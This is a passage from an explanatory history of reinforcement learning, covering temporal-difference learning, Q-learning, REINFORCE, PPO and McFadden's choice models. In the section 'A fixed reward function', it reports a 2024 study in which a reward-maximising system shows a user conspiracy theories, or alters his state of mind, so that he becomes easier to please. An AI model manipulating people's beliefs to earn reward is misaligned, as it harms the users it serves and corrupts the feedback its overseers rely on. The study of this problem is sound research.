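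When rewards arrive during the sequence, P_t is a prediction of the discounted total of future rewards, and the difference between successive predictions becomes r_{t+1} + γP_{t+1} − P_t, the temporal-difference error. The pole-balancing critic had already used this error.

When λ is below 1, the method learns different predictions from one that waits for the outcome. Sutton argued that these predictions are often better, and illustrated this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. The player then reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. Although the win was probably luck, a method that learns only from outcomes would rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one. TD(0) would rate it as poor, because it led to a position that usually loses.

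This reasoning fails if the route to a position affects the outcome. For example, the bad position might always lead to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one. TD(0) would then miss a real advantage that learning from the final outcome would have detected. TD(0) relies on the Markov property, which means that the current position contains everything relevant about the future.

### The random walk

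Sutton tested the idea on a simple random walk over seven states, A to G, arranged in a row. Each walk starts at D and moves one step left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, where the outcome is 0, or G, where it is 1. The correct prediction for each state is the probability of finishing at G, which is 1/6 from B, 1/3 from C, 1/2 from D, 2/3 from E and 5/6 from F. The learner has one weight for each of these five states and uses it as the prediction for that state.

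Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained the learner with seven values of λ from 0 to 1. He measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the learned predictions and the correct probabilities, averaged over the 100 sets.

In the first experiment, the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its weights stopped changing. TD(0) had the lowest error, and TD(1), which is equivalent to the Widrow-Hoff rule, had the highest. The journal had printed the wrong graph. The corrected one, in an *Erratum*, shows errors between 0.19 and 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference is real but modest.

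The result is surprising because the Widrow-Hoff rule, trained this way, minimises the error on the training data. But the outcomes of only ten walks depend a good deal on luck, and fitting them as closely as possible means fitting the luck too. In the board game, suppose that ten recorded games passed through the bad position, that the player won only one of them, and that this was also the only game with the unfamiliar position. The Widrow-Hoff rule gives the unfamiliar position a value of 1 and the bad one 0.1. TD(0) gives both a value of 0.1, because in the records the unfamiliar position always led to the bad one.

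In the second experiment, Sutton presented each training set only once and updated the weights after every walk. All predictions started at 0.5, and he tried a range of learning rates. TD(1) again did worst at every learning rate, but the best λ was now about 0.3. TD(0) learned more slowly because it passes information back only one step at a time. If a walk goes from D to E to F and then finishes at G, TD(0) changes only the prediction for F. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ at 0.3, the prediction for F rises by 0.05, the one for E by 0.015 and the one for D by 0.0045.

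### What Sutton proved

Before 1988 no one had proved that any temporal-difference method would arrive at the right predictions. In 1977 Witten sketched a proof for his adaptive controller, but Sutton noted that the sketch left out many steps and that the theorem now appeared to be false.

Sutton proved that, under certain conditions, the expected value of each TD(0) prediction converges to the correct value from any starting weights. The predictions themselves keep fluctuating around that value as new sequences come in. The proof requires the sequences to come from a Markov process that has a finite number of states and is certain to end, such as the random walk. The predictions must be weighted sums of the observations, and the observations for the different states must be linearly independent, meaning that no state's list of observations is a weighted sum of the others'. The learner must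 change its weights only after each complete sequence, and the learning rate must be small enough.

A second theorem explains the first experiment. If the learner goes through a fixed training set repeatedly, TD(0) converges to the maximum-likelihood predictions, which would be correct if the true probability of each step equalled its frequency in the data. Computing these predictions directly would require a record of every pair of states. Sutton did not prove that TD methods learn faster in general, and he left open whether TD(λ) converges for values of λ between 0 and 1. Peter Dayan extended the convergence proof to those values in 1992.

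Linear independence is a strict condition because it requires at least as many observed features as there are states. Later proofs allowed fewer features, with which the method settles on an approximation, but still required that no feature be a linear combination of the others. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024), Wang and Zhang removed that requirement. They showed that redundant features can allow several sets of final weights, but all of them produce essentially the same predictions. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) added the first results on how fast the method converges in this case.

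Sutton's theory also requires every sequence to end in a real outcome, which rules out the consistent but useless scores that Samuel had tried to guard against. Samuel's checkers program never adjusted its score for the last position to match the win or loss. Sutton thought this might explain why the program sometimes got worse during long sessions of self-play. Samuel had found that setting the program's largest weight to zero could get it improving again.

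### Conditioning in animals

Sutton and Barto also used the method to explain how animals learn. If a bell sounds before every puff of air to a person's eye, the person soon blinks at the bell alone. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that learning of this kind depends on surprise. In simplified form, the association V between each signal and the puff changes after every trial by

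ΔV = β (R − V_total)

where R is the strength of the puff, V_total is the sum of the associations of all the signals present, and β is a learning rate. The rule explains an effect called blocking. Once the bell fully predicts the puff, R − V_total is zero. If the experimenter now adds a light to the bell, the person learns almost nothing about the light, even though a puff follows it every time.

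In 1981 Sutton and Barto pointed out that this rule is nearly identical to Widrow and Hoff's. They attributed the match to the similar demands of the two problems, so it looks like another case of two fields arriving at the same formula independently.

The Rescorla-Wagner model treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't predict how the time between the bell and the puff affects learning, although that interval matters a great deal. Sutton and Barto's first model of events within a trial, also from 1981, owed much to Klopf. It treated every change in the output of a neuron-like element as reinforcement, so an association grew stronger when the puff started and weaker when it stopped. John Moore and colleagues later found that this model failed on a standard laboratory procedure in which the bell and the puff stop at the same moment. It predicted that the animal would never learn the connection.

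Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, corrected this by treating the presence of the puff, rather than its start or end, as the reward r. Only the learned part of the prediction still affected learning through its changes. The resulting learning signal is the temporal-difference error, and they described the model as a minor variant of the critic. The model also covers second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has already learned to respond to the bell learns to respond to a light that comes before it. The bell raises the prediction, and this rise strengthens the association with the light even if no puff follows.

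In the 1990s, recordings by Wolfram Schultz and others showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error signal. They fire at an unexpected reward. After the monkey learns that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead, and they fire less than usual if the predicted reward does not come.

### Watkins and dynamic programming

Sutton had shown how to predict, and after a chance meeting with him, Christopher Watkins worked out how a learner could find the best actions. In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins describes himself as a "thoroughly unsuccessful" graduate student at Cambridge, where he had tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of child development. He left for a job at Philips Research Laboratories in Surrey, which sent him to a machine learning workshop in California in 1987. Bored during a talk, he interrupted to ask whether the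 speaker had done any work on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers in the coffee break, including the 1983 article on pole balancing.

Watkins read the article repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm seemed to him unrelated to any existing theory, and he went to the Philips library to look for one that would explain it. There he found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, from which he learned about Markov decision processes and how to calculate the best policy for them. Watkins asked what a small animal could do if it lived in such a process, meeting one state at a time without the full table of rewards and probabilities. He concluded that it could carry out dynamic programming incrementally, with each experience.

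Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), showed how this works for a fixed policy. The Bellman equation then needs no maximum over actions:

V(s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where a is the action that the policy chooses in s, and R(s,a) is the average reward for it. Dynamic programming computes the right-hand side from the table. A learner without the table uses the reward it has just received instead of R(s,a), and the value of the state it has just reached instead of the average over all possible next states. The difference between the two sides is then the temporal-difference error. A single experience is a noisy sample, but many small corrections average out the noise. Barto and colleagues noted that Paul Werbos had already suggested such methods in 1977, under the name heuristic dynamic programming.

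This explains the critic, but knowing the value of each state is not enough to choose an action, because the learner must also know where each action leads. Watkins avoided the problem by learning a separate value for every action in every state. Q(s,a) is the discounted total of reward to be expected from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. To act well, the learner only has to pick the action with the highest Q. After each step, it makes one correction:

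Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The term max_b Q(s′,b) is the highest value in the table for any action in the next state. The learner uses this value even if it then tries a different action, so it can experiment without lowering its estimate of the reward the best policy would get.

The machine from the dynamic programming example illustrates the rule. The rewards are the same and γ is still 0.9, but the owner now has to discover the rewards by trying actions. All Q values start at zero, and α is 0.5.

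| Week | State and action | Reward | Highest Q in next state | New Q for this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, run | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 2 | worn, run | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| 3 | worn, repair | 0 | 5 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25 |
| 4 | good, run | 10 | 2.25 | 5 + 0.5 × (12.03 − 5) = 8.51 |

After week 3, repair already has the higher value in the table, although it has earned nothing itself, because it leads to a state with a higher value. But if the owner runs the worn machine in week 5, the value of running it rises to 4.01, above the 2.25 for repair. An owner who then always chose the action with the higher Q would never repair the machine again, although repair is the better choice. The value of running would climb towards 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 while the value of repair stayed at 2.25, because Q changes only for actions that the owner tries.

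The learner has to keep exploring, but Q-learning does not specify how. Watkins's lecture slides illustrate this with a learner crossing a grid to reach a goal. The reward is -0.001 for each step, -0.02 for a step through a puddle, and 1 for reaching the goal. The learner takes a random action one time in ten, but early chance successes can still influence its routes for a long time, and parts of the grid may remain unexplored. Watkins regards the control of exploration as the missing half of the algorithm.

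### The convergence proof

Watkins submitted his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May 1989, with Barto as external examiner. In the abstract he said he had proved that the method works, but on his web page about the thesis he now calls the argument a sketch of a proof. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to him that the argument did not establish convergence with probability 1. This means that the learner's table settles on the correct values, except on sequences of experience whose total probability is zero. It is stronger than Sutton's 1988 result, which concerned only the average of the predictions.

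Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, closed the gap. They proved that all the Q values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, the process is Markov, the rewards are bounded, and γ is less than 1.
- The learner keeps a separate entry in a table for every state and action.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
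- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfies this. The corrections can then add up to any distance, so a bad starting value does no lasting harm, but they shrink fast enough for the noise to die out.

The proof uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The cards are stacked from newest to oldest, and the bottom card holds the starting values of Q. To play an action in a state, the player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads equals the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the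 next match. If no match remains, the game ends and the player receives the starting value of Q for that state and action.

Watkins and Dayan showed that the learner's current Q values equal the best achievable values in this card game. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, so the Q values approach the correct ones.

The proof does not cover a learner that replaces the table with a neural network or another approximation, and Watkins had already shown in the thesis that Q-learning may then fail to converge correctly. Even for tables, such proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed article on actor-critic methods in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to the article's own erratum. Zhang therefore wrote convergence proofs for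 Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The learner in these proofs follows a fixed policy that keeps reaching every state and action. Zhang expects the proofs to be considerably harder for learners that change their policy as they learn, as the pole-balancing controller did.

### A fixed reward function

All these results assume that the average reward for an action in a given state stays the same, however the learner got there and whenever it acts. Watkins and Dayan let individual rewards vary at random around that average. The deck of cards depends on this assumption, because an old card is useful only if it is a sample of the same reward as a new one. If an action earns a reward of 10 on each of its first 999 trials and 2 after that, a learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial moves the estimate only a thousandth of the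 way to 2 on the 1,000th trial.

A designer can often make the assumption hold by adding information to the state. If a machine earns less the longer it has gone without a repair, the state can include the number of weeks since the last one. This makes the table bigger, but the theorem applies again.

This works less well when the rewards come from a person whose judgments change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who at first doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he gives it a reward of −100, but he also becomes a believer and gives it 100 each time after that. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step, over more than two steps, its best policy is to show him the theories every time. A system trained on Bob's initial preferences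 would avoid this, but if he already believed the theories at the start, it would keep showing them to him.

Adding Bob's state of mind to the state makes the reward a fixed function again. But a system that can change his state of mind then earns more reward by making him easier to please. The mathematics doesn't determine whether Bob's earlier or later judgments should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding this and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that in many settings its best policy was to do nothing.

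## Policy gradients and the baseline, 1984 to 1992

Q-learning chooses actions by their estimated values, while a second family of methods from the same years directly adjusts the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After every reward, the learner changes its weights so that actions that turned out well become more likely. The actor in the pole-balancing controller already worked this way, but no one had proved that its adjustments would increase the reward.

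### Reinforcement comparison

A learner of this kind has to decide which rewards count as good. In his doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1984) examined simple tasks in which this is surprisingly hard. Suppose one slot machine pays out on 80% of plays and another on 90%. A learner that takes every payout as proof of a good choice will usually conclude that it chose well, whichever machine it started with. If the machines pay out on 10% and 20% of plays instead, a learner that takes every failure as proof that the other machine is better will keep switching between them.

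Sutton's solution was to compare each reward r with a running average r̄ of earlier rewards, and to learn from the difference r − r̄. He called this reinforcement comparison. After each play, the learner also moves the average a small part of the way towards the new reward:

r̄ ← r̄ + β (r − r̄)

If a payout is worth 1 and the learner has played the 80% and 90% machines equally often, r̄ is about 0.85. A payout then counts as +0.15 and a failure as −0.85. The worse machine averages 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.85 = −0.05, and the better one averages +0.05. With the 10% and 20% machines, r̄ is about 0.15, and the averages are again −0.05 and +0.05. The same rule therefore works whether success is common or rare.

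The running average is a very simple critic that makes the same prediction in every situation. Sutton tested it alongside many other learning rules, including one from the theory of learning automata, on a single neuron-like unit with two possible outputs. According to Ronald Williams, who later analysed these methods, a rule with reinforcement comparison did better than all the others.

### Williams's estimator

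In 1986, Williams, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton published the work that made backpropagation the standard way to train networks with several layers. That year Williams also wrote a technical report on reinforcement learning at the University of California, San Diego. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) combined the results of this report and several later ones. He named his family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for their update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

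In the simplest case there is one situation, and each action brings an immediate reward. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner takes action a, and r(a) the average reward for that action. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The learner can change π through its weights w, and it needs the gradient ∇J, which shows how J would change with each weight. The weights affect only the probabilities, so

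∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The learner can't compute this sum, because it doesn't know the rewards for all the actions and can try only one action at a time. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇ ln π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so ∇π(a) can be replaced by π(a) ∇ ln π(a):

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ ln π(a) = E[ r ∇ ln π(a) ]

Each term now has the weight π(a), the probability that the learner takes that action. The gradient is therefore the average, over many trials, of the reward times the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action. After each trial, the learner can multiply these two quantities and change its weights by a small multiple of the result. A single result may be far off, but the errors average out to zero, so the estimate is unbiased.

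The learner can compute ∇ ln π(a) from its own policy. It doesn't need a model of how the reward is produced, and the reward need not be a smooth function of anything, so a rule, a game or a person can supply it.

Williams's full rule also subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

Δw = α (r − b) ∇ ln π(a)

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, which takes two lines to prove:

E[ b ∇ ln π(a) ] = b Σ π(a) ∇π(a)/π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a)

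b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so any change in the weights that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The proof works for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action just taken. The baseline can depend on the situation or on earlier rewards, so Sutton's running average qualifies as long as it leaves out the current reward.

### An example with rewards of 10 and 11

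Suppose that action A always earns 10 and action B always earns 11. The learner has one weight w and chooses B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but here it describes how a machine chooses. Williams used it because it was common in neural networks. The gradient of the log probability is 1 − p if the learner chooses B and −p if it chooses A. At the start w is 0, so p is 0.5 and the two gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. The table gives (r − b) times the gradient for four baselines. A positive number makes B more likely.

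| Baseline b | After A | After B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −5.00 | +5.50 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | +0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 100 | +45.00 | −44.50 | 0.25 | 44.75 |

The average is 0.25 in every row, as the proof requires, but the spread varies greatly. Without a baseline, the learner makes whichever action it has just taken much more likely, and it comes to prefer B only because the update after B is slightly larger. It would have to average 441 trials to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the size of the gradient. Most of each reward is the 10 that both actions earn, which doesn't help the learner tell them apart. A baseline of 10.5, the average reward, removes this shared part, and every trial then moves the weight in the right direction by the right amount. Choosing A also helps, because its reward is below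 average and the learner makes A less likely. A badly chosen baseline, such as 100, increases the noise.

Noise slows the learner and can also have permanent effects. Williams pointed out that a learner with no baseline follows a kind of biased random walk and has some chance of settling on the worse action for good. For example, with α at 0.1, about 22% of runs start with three choices of A in a row, which lower the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.38, then 0.29, then 0.24. With any baseline between 10 and 11, the learner always moves towards B.

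The average reward isn't always the best baseline. When p reaches 0.9, the average is 10.9, which gives an update of 0.81 after A and 0.01 after B. A baseline of 10.1 would give an update of 0.09 after either one. In 1990 Peter Dayan studied the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, but it is harder to estimate than the average, and his simulations suggested that it speeds up learning only slightly.

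Adding 100 to both rewards would soon raise the running average by 100 as well, and the updates would then be the same as before. This is useful when the rewards come from a model fitted to human comparisons, because the zero point of those rewards is arbitrary.

The baseline also affects how much the learner explores, which Q-learning does not specify. Williams studied a unit that picks a number at random from a normal distribution and learns both its mean and its standard deviation. When a number does better than recent ones, the unit narrows its search if the number was within one standard deviation of the mean and widens it if the number was farther away. Without a baseline, and with rewards that are never negative, the search could shrink to a single point before the mean had reached a good value.

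### Why it was slow

Williams designed REINFORCE for whole networks. Each unit produces 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights and inputs, and every unit receives the same reward. If a unit produces output y when its probability of producing 1 was p, the weight on its input x changes by

Δw = α (r − r̄) (y − p) x

If the unit produced a 1 and the reward was above average, it becomes more likely to produce a 1 for similar inputs. The unit needs no information about the rest of the network. Klopf's neurons also learned individually, but each learned from its own inputs, while Williams's units all share one reward. Williams proved that the average change in the weights points in a direction that increases the expected reward, unless the gradient is zero. The theorem also covers some existing rules for learning automata and one of Barto's rules for networks. It doesn't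 guarantee that the weights will settle on a good solution, and Williams listed the lack of a general convergence theory among the method's main disadvantages.

Each unit's effect on the reward is hard to detect because all the other units are varying too. Suppose the reward is the sum of contributions from 101 units, each +1 or −1 at random. For any one unit, the other 100 add noise with a standard deviation of 10, so it takes roughly a hundred trials for that unit's contribution to stand out. Backpropagation avoids this problem by working backwards from the output error through the known connections between units, calculating how much each weight contributed.

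Backpropagation was the obvious choice for networks trained on labelled data, where the correct output is known. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that his group was training multilayer networks by reinforcement learning before backpropagation came out. He was very excited about this work, but backpropagation was much faster. Anderson (1986) compared the two approaches on the same tasks in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*. Both trained the hidden units, those between input and output, far more successfully than older methods had. For pole balancing, Anderson then combined them, using backpropagation inside the network and reinforcement learning to choose the actions.

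Williams showed that his theory allows backpropagation to be combined with REINFORCE. If only the output units are random, backpropagation can calculate ∇ ln π(a) for every weight in the network, and the learner multiplies the result by the reward minus the baseline, r − b. Far fewer units then add noise. The learner still needs an estimator such as REINFORCE to turn the reward into a gradient. Modern neural networks that learn from reward generally combine backpropagation with an estimator in this way.

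### One score for a whole sequence

Williams also extended the method to a sequence of actions with a single reward at the end. The probability of the whole sequence is a product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the rule becomes

Δw = α (r − b) Σ ∇ ln π(a_t)

where a_t is the action at step t. The learner adds up the gradients as it goes along and multiplies the total by r − b at the end, so it needs to store only one running sum for each weight.

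Policy gradients suit tasks such as writing an answer to a question, where a judge can grade the finished text but would struggle to grade the first six words. If the answer's grade is higher than expected, the update makes every word in it more likely in its context. The learner doesn't need a correct answer to copy or an estimate of how good a partial answer is.

The basic policy gradient method assigns credit crudely. If an excellent answer contains one foolish sentence, the method reinforces that sentence as much as the rest, and only many other answers can correct this. Williams found the version for sequences "especially slow", which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps. If rewards arrive along the way, the learner can do better by crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it.

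In his experiments, Williams trained networks on tasks with known correct answers but gave them only a reward. He often had to choose the reward function carefully, because some of the more obvious choices had severe false maxima, where the network had not solved the task but any small change to its weights would lower the reward. In other experiments, Williams and Jing Peng added to the reward a term for entropy, which is higher when the network's choices are more varied. This helped some networks avoid settling too early on a mediocre solution.

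### From REINFORCE to PPO

In the early 1990s, even Williams and his colleagues thought another method, Q-learning, was more promising. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992), Sutton, Barto and Williams described actor-critic learning and Q-learning as the two main types of algorithm for training neural networks on control problems. They chose to present Q-learning because it was simpler, had a better-developed theory and often converged faster in practice.

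But Q-learning's convergence proof covered only tables. With a neural network, a tiny change in the estimated values can switch the learner abruptly from one action to another, whereas a policy made of probabilities changes gradually. In 1999 Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour returned to Williams's approach and proved the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

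Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and d(s) measures how often the learner visits s, with later visits discounted. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, whereas in Watkins's Q the learner takes the best possible actions afterwards. Changing the policy also changes which states the learner visits, but the formula contains no gradient of d(s). The learner can therefore estimate ∇J from its own experience without knowing how its actions affect how often it visits each state.

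A critic can estimate Q, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the final result. Sutton and his co-authors proved that, if this estimate has a suitable form, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. This method can also use a baseline, usually V(s), the expected return from state s. The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. If the critic's values are correct, the temporal-difference error equals the advantage on average. In the pole-balancing controller of 1983, the critic's previous prediction already served as such a baseline.

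One practical problem remained. The gradient is valid only for the policy that produced the data, so after each update the learner needs fresh experience. Reusing old data is cheaper, but several updates in the same direction can carry the policy so far that it collapses. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in 2017 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

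min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.6, where ρ is 1.2. If the same action has a negative advantage, lowering its probability helps only until the probability reaches 0.4.

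Taking the minimum ensures that the clip never removes the incentive to correct a mistake. If other updates have lowered the probability of the good action to 0.35, ρ is 0.7 and the objective uses 0.7A instead of the clipped 0.8A, so raising the probability still increases the objective. The clip removes the incentive to move a probability further in the favored direction but doesn't prevent it from moving, since an update for one action can also change the probabilities of others.

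Before the first update, ρ is 1 for every action and the gradient of ρA is A ∇ ln π(a|s), which is Williams's rule with the advantage A in place of r − b. OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human comparisons. Some developers have since returned to simpler methods closer to REINFORCE, using the average score of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

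## Inferring preferences from choices: travellers and a bus mechanic, 1974 to 1987

Every reinforcement learner described so far starts with a reward and has to find the behaviour that earns it. Economists in the same years worked in the opposite direction, recording what people did and trying to infer the values behind it.

Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, inferred commuters' preferences from their choices. Around 1970, transport planners mostly forecast traffic with gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that the flow of travellers between two zones grows with the number of people or jobs there and shrinks with travel time, much as gravity does with mass and distance. In an article in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls that adding up trips by zone discarded useful details, such as whether a traveller had a car available, and that it was very hard to get a relevant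 answer about a new railway from a gravity model. In 1971 he proposed modelling the choices of individual travellers instead.

### Utility with noise

McFadden assumed that each traveller picks the option with the highest utility, the economists' term for how much a person values something. The utility of option i is

U_i = v_i + ε_i

The systematic part v_i depends on things the economist can measure, such as fare and travel time. The noise ε_i covers everything else that matters to this traveller, such as a dislike of crowds. Travellers know their own ε, but the economist doesn't and treats it as random.

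Thurstone's model of comparative judgment has the same structure, but its noise has a different meaning. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a paper for McFadden's Nobel prize, that psychologists regarded choice itself as probabilistic. McFadden treated each choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to the economist's ignorance.

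For the noise, McFadden used the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that ε falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The chance that the utility of option j falls below some level u is then

exp(−e^(−(u − v_j))) = exp(−e^(v_j) e^(−u))

If the noise terms are independent, the chance that every option falls below u is the product of these expressions. The exponents add up, which gives

exp(−S e^(−u)), where S = Σ e^(v_j)

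Option i wins at level u if its own utility is u and all the others are lower. The probability density for this is e^(v_i) e^(−u) exp(−S e^(−u)), and integrating it over all levels u gives

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_j)

This is the conditional logit model, which McFadden set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(v_A) gives the probability of choosing A as 1/(1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B))), which is the Bradley-Terry model with utilities as scores.

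For example, a commuter's v might fall by 0.05 for every minute of travel and by 0.4 for every dollar. A car trip of 30 minutes that costs $3 has a v of −2.7, and a bus trip of 50 minutes that costs $1 has a v of −2.9. The difference is 0.2, so the probability of driving is 55%. Utility has no natural unit, but dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives the value of this commuter's time in dollars, which is 12.5 cents a minute or $7.50 an hour. In practice, the economist has only the recorded choices and looks for the weights that make them most probable.

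Because v depends on an option's time and cost and not on its name, the model can predict demand for an option that doesn't exist yet. A new train that takes 35 minutes and costs $1.50 has a v of −2.35. The formula then gives 31% to the car, 25% to the bus and 44% to the train. The original Bradley-Terry model has a separate score for each item, so it can't predict how often people will choose a new one. Reward models are like McFadden's model because they compute a score from the text of an answer, so they can score answers that no one has judged.

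### The BART forecast

San Francisco was about to open a new railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), and McFadden used it as a test. His team surveyed residents in 1972 and a larger group in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all trips to work. McFadden forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. Melvin Webber, who worked on the wider study of BART at Berkeley, reports in ACCESS Magazine that BART had expected 258,500 weekday riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

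McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Errors in different parts of the model can cancel, so a correct total doesn't show that the team had estimated the preferences correctly.

A known weakness of the logit formula would lead one to expect the overestimate of bus use, although McFadden doesn't attribute the error to it. The ratio of P(car) to P(bus) is exp(v_car − v_bus), regardless of what other options are available. This is Luce's choice axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example above, the train therefore takes the same share of drivers and bus passengers, 44%. Real bus passengers would probably switch more readily than drivers, because a train is more like a bus than like a car.

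The economist Gerard Debreu had raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Economists usually illustrate it with buses. If half the commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an otherwise identical blue bus should leave half of them driving. The formula instead predicts a third for each option. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated noise and varying tastes. In the nested logit model, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s, the commuter in effect chooses between car and bus first and then picks a colour, so half still drive and a quarter take each bus. McFadden and Kenneth Train later showed that a mixture of logit models for groups with different tastes can approximate any well-behaved random utility model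 as closely as one likes, though it takes more computation.

In 1975 the British statistician Robin Plackett extended Luce's assumption to complete rankings, such as the finishing order of a race. His model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the winner from all the runners, then the runner-up from the rest, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths of 50, 30 and 20, the order A, B, C has a probability of 50/100 × 30/50 = 0.30. McFadden's model gives the same probabilities when a Gumbel noise term is drawn for each option and the options are sorted by total utility. Lambert and colleagues mention Plackett's model as one that developers might consider for reward models.

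### Choices that no single score can explain

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices form cycles. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from a series of five. Across the series, the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc. Some overlooked the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and chose the bigger prize, but preferred the last gamble to the first, where the difference was obvious. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed prone to such choices, so the experiment shows that cycles exist but not how common they are.

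If each answer has a fixed score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, noise can explain an occasional cycle but not a regular one. Differences in taste between judges can explain regular cycles. If a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then every judge is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. A model with three groups of judges fits these choices perfectly. A single reward model fitted to all the comparisons would give the three answers the same score and hide the disagreement.

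Daniel Kahneman and Tversky raised a different problem in their prospect theory of 1979. They asked people to imagine that they had received 1,000 and could either take another 500 for certain or gamble on an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. Other people imagined that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value gains and losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

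An economist can add the reference point to v, so that the same 1,500 has one utility as a gain and another as a loss. The model then fits both majorities, but it doesn't determine which shows what people really value. McFadden came to accept that choices depend on context and perception. He argues that people also learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their interests, so forecasts based on self-interest are often approximately right.

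### Harold Zurcher's buses

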